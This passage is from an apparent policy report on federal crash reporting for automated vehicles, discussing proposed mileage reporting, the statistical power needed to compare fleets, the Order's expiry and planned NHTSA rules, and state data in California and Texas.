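Operators would have to report miles in the same categories as crashes. IIHS asked for miles by location but did not mention driving mode. Virginia's split between ADS-engaged and other miles would still group cars that have a safety monitor with cars that don't. NHTSA would need to collect driverless and monitored miles separately, using the driver types already on the crash form.

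| Comparison | Would monthly miles by city and driving mode be enough? |
|---|---|
| Two driverless fleets in the same city | Yes, if both report light contacts in the same way |
| One company's cars with and without monitors | Yes, within the same city |
| One company before and after a software update | Roughly, if most of the fleet updated at about the same time |
| Freeways and city streets | No, it would need miles by class of road |
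| Night and daytime driving | No |
| Crashes into stopped cars | Only partly, because hours matter more |
| Robotaxis and human drivers | No, it would also need a matching definition of a crash |

Good data would still take time to accumulate. Suppose two fleets drive the same distance and one crashes twice as often per mile. The worse fleet should have a share p = ⅔ of all the crashes, compared with half if they were equally safe. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level, the two fleets together need about this many crashes:

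n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² ÷ (p − 0.5)² ≈ 68

Waymo's rate in Austin was about 5.3 reported crashes per million miles, so a rival with twice that rate would have 10.6. Together the two fleets would reach 68 crashes after driving 4.3 million miles each, which would take about 11 weeks at the 406,000 miles a week that Waymo averaged there in spring 2026. Air bag crashes are a fairer measure but much rarer. At Waymo's rate of 0.35 per million miles, the same comparison would take 65 million miles per fleet, or about three years at the same pace.

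With monthly mileage, readers could therefore soon compare operators on all reported crashes, including trivial ones, but comparing them on severe crashes would take longer. Combining data from several cities would shorten that time, as long as readers first compared like with like within each city.

A mileage rule would also need to stop companies from withholding the figures. Companies can currently claim confidentiality for only three entries on the form, and NHTSA would have to decide whether to add mileage to them. Virginia noted that Waymo and Tesla already publish national totals, which would weaken a claim that such numbers are secret.

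### How long the Order lasts

The Third Amended Order runs from 24 April 2025 to 24 April 2028, unless NHTSA amends it again or replaces it with a permanent rule.

The budget office approves the order's paperwork on a separate timetable. It granted emergency approval for six months in June 2021, according to NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2021). On 6 March 2023 it approved the reporting for another three years. When NHTSA began the renewal on 4 March 2026, it asked to extend a current approval (NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*). By late May it was asking for a "reinstatement" of a previous one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed. NHTSA had prepared its formal justification by early June. It is unclear whether the budget office has granted the request.

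A lapse could matter if NHTSA tried to fine a company for missing a report during it. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number. The company could use this as a defence, although the Act has exceptions for investigations of particular companies. So far the problem seems theoretical, because companies kept reporting after the March anniversary, and NHTSA's public files run to at least 15 May 2026.

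### The two planned rules

NHTSA plans to turn the Order into a regulation, listed in the federal government's agenda of planned rules as RIN 2127-AM63. A regulation would not expire after three years, and NHTSA would normally have to consult the public before changing it, as the Alliance wants.

NHTSA's early description of this rule went further than its description in May 2026. The law firm Honigman quoted the agency's plan to consider requiring "deployed fleet numbers and vehicle miles traveled" and possibly covering more kinds of incident. NHTSA was due to publish the proposal in November 2025 but was still "developing" it at the end of July 2026.

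The refusal does not strictly contradict the plan. In May, responding to comments on a paperwork renewal, NHTSA wrote that it would keep the Order unchanged "at this time" and that the rulemaking might give the public another chance to comment. But the agency has since defended a narrower Order, and its plan to "consider" mileage does not commit it to requiring mileage reports. Supporters of mileage reporting will have their best opportunity when the proposal appears.

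NHTSA is also working on a rule for assessing the safety of an ADS, RIN 2127-AM99. The Office of Management and Budget's agenda entry listed it at the earliest stage, with an advance notice asking for ideas planned for October 2026. NHTSA intends to define the driving skills an ADS needs, design repeatable tests of them, and find measures that predict and track safety outcomes for each. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said the government aimed to finish before the end of President Trump's term, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The term ends in January 2029, nine months after the Order is due to expire.

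Tracking outcomes would probably require measuring how much each system drives, which could be another way for mileage to enter federal rules. But a test that every company passes would show only that each met a minimum. A third possible source of data was AV STEP, a proposed programme under which companies would have volunteered for federal evaluation and greater transparency. NHTSA withdrew the proposal, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

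### California and Texas

California already collects some of the data that commenters want from NHTSA. Companies report test miles to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, and those that carry passengers in automated vehicles file quarterly data, including mileage, with its utilities commission. These figures do little to help compare Waymo with Tesla, because they don't cover Tesla's Level 2 service in the state.

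Waymo's and Tesla's driverless cars share streets in Texas. The state's Senate Bill 2807 took effect in September 2025, and since 28 May 2026 companies have needed state authorisation to carry goods or passengers commercially in automated vehicles. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026) mentions reporting requirements among the conditions. These seem to leave a gap, since the Reason Foundation's *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program* (2026), submitted to a state senate committee in August, argued that the state needed more data before judging the results. Texas does not appear to publish each operator's monthly miles. Doing so would remove the need to estimate Waymo's mileage in Austin and to piece together Tesla's from company announcements.

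A Texas mileage rule could help researchers compare Waymo and Tesla more than any data California collects, but it would leave out Zoox in Las Vegas and every other fleet outside Texas. Virginia warned NHTSA that weaker federal reporting would push more states to write their own rules, each with its own format. The Alliance proposes prohibiting separate state reports. If Congress did that without adding mileage to the federal reports, researchers would also lose California's figures.
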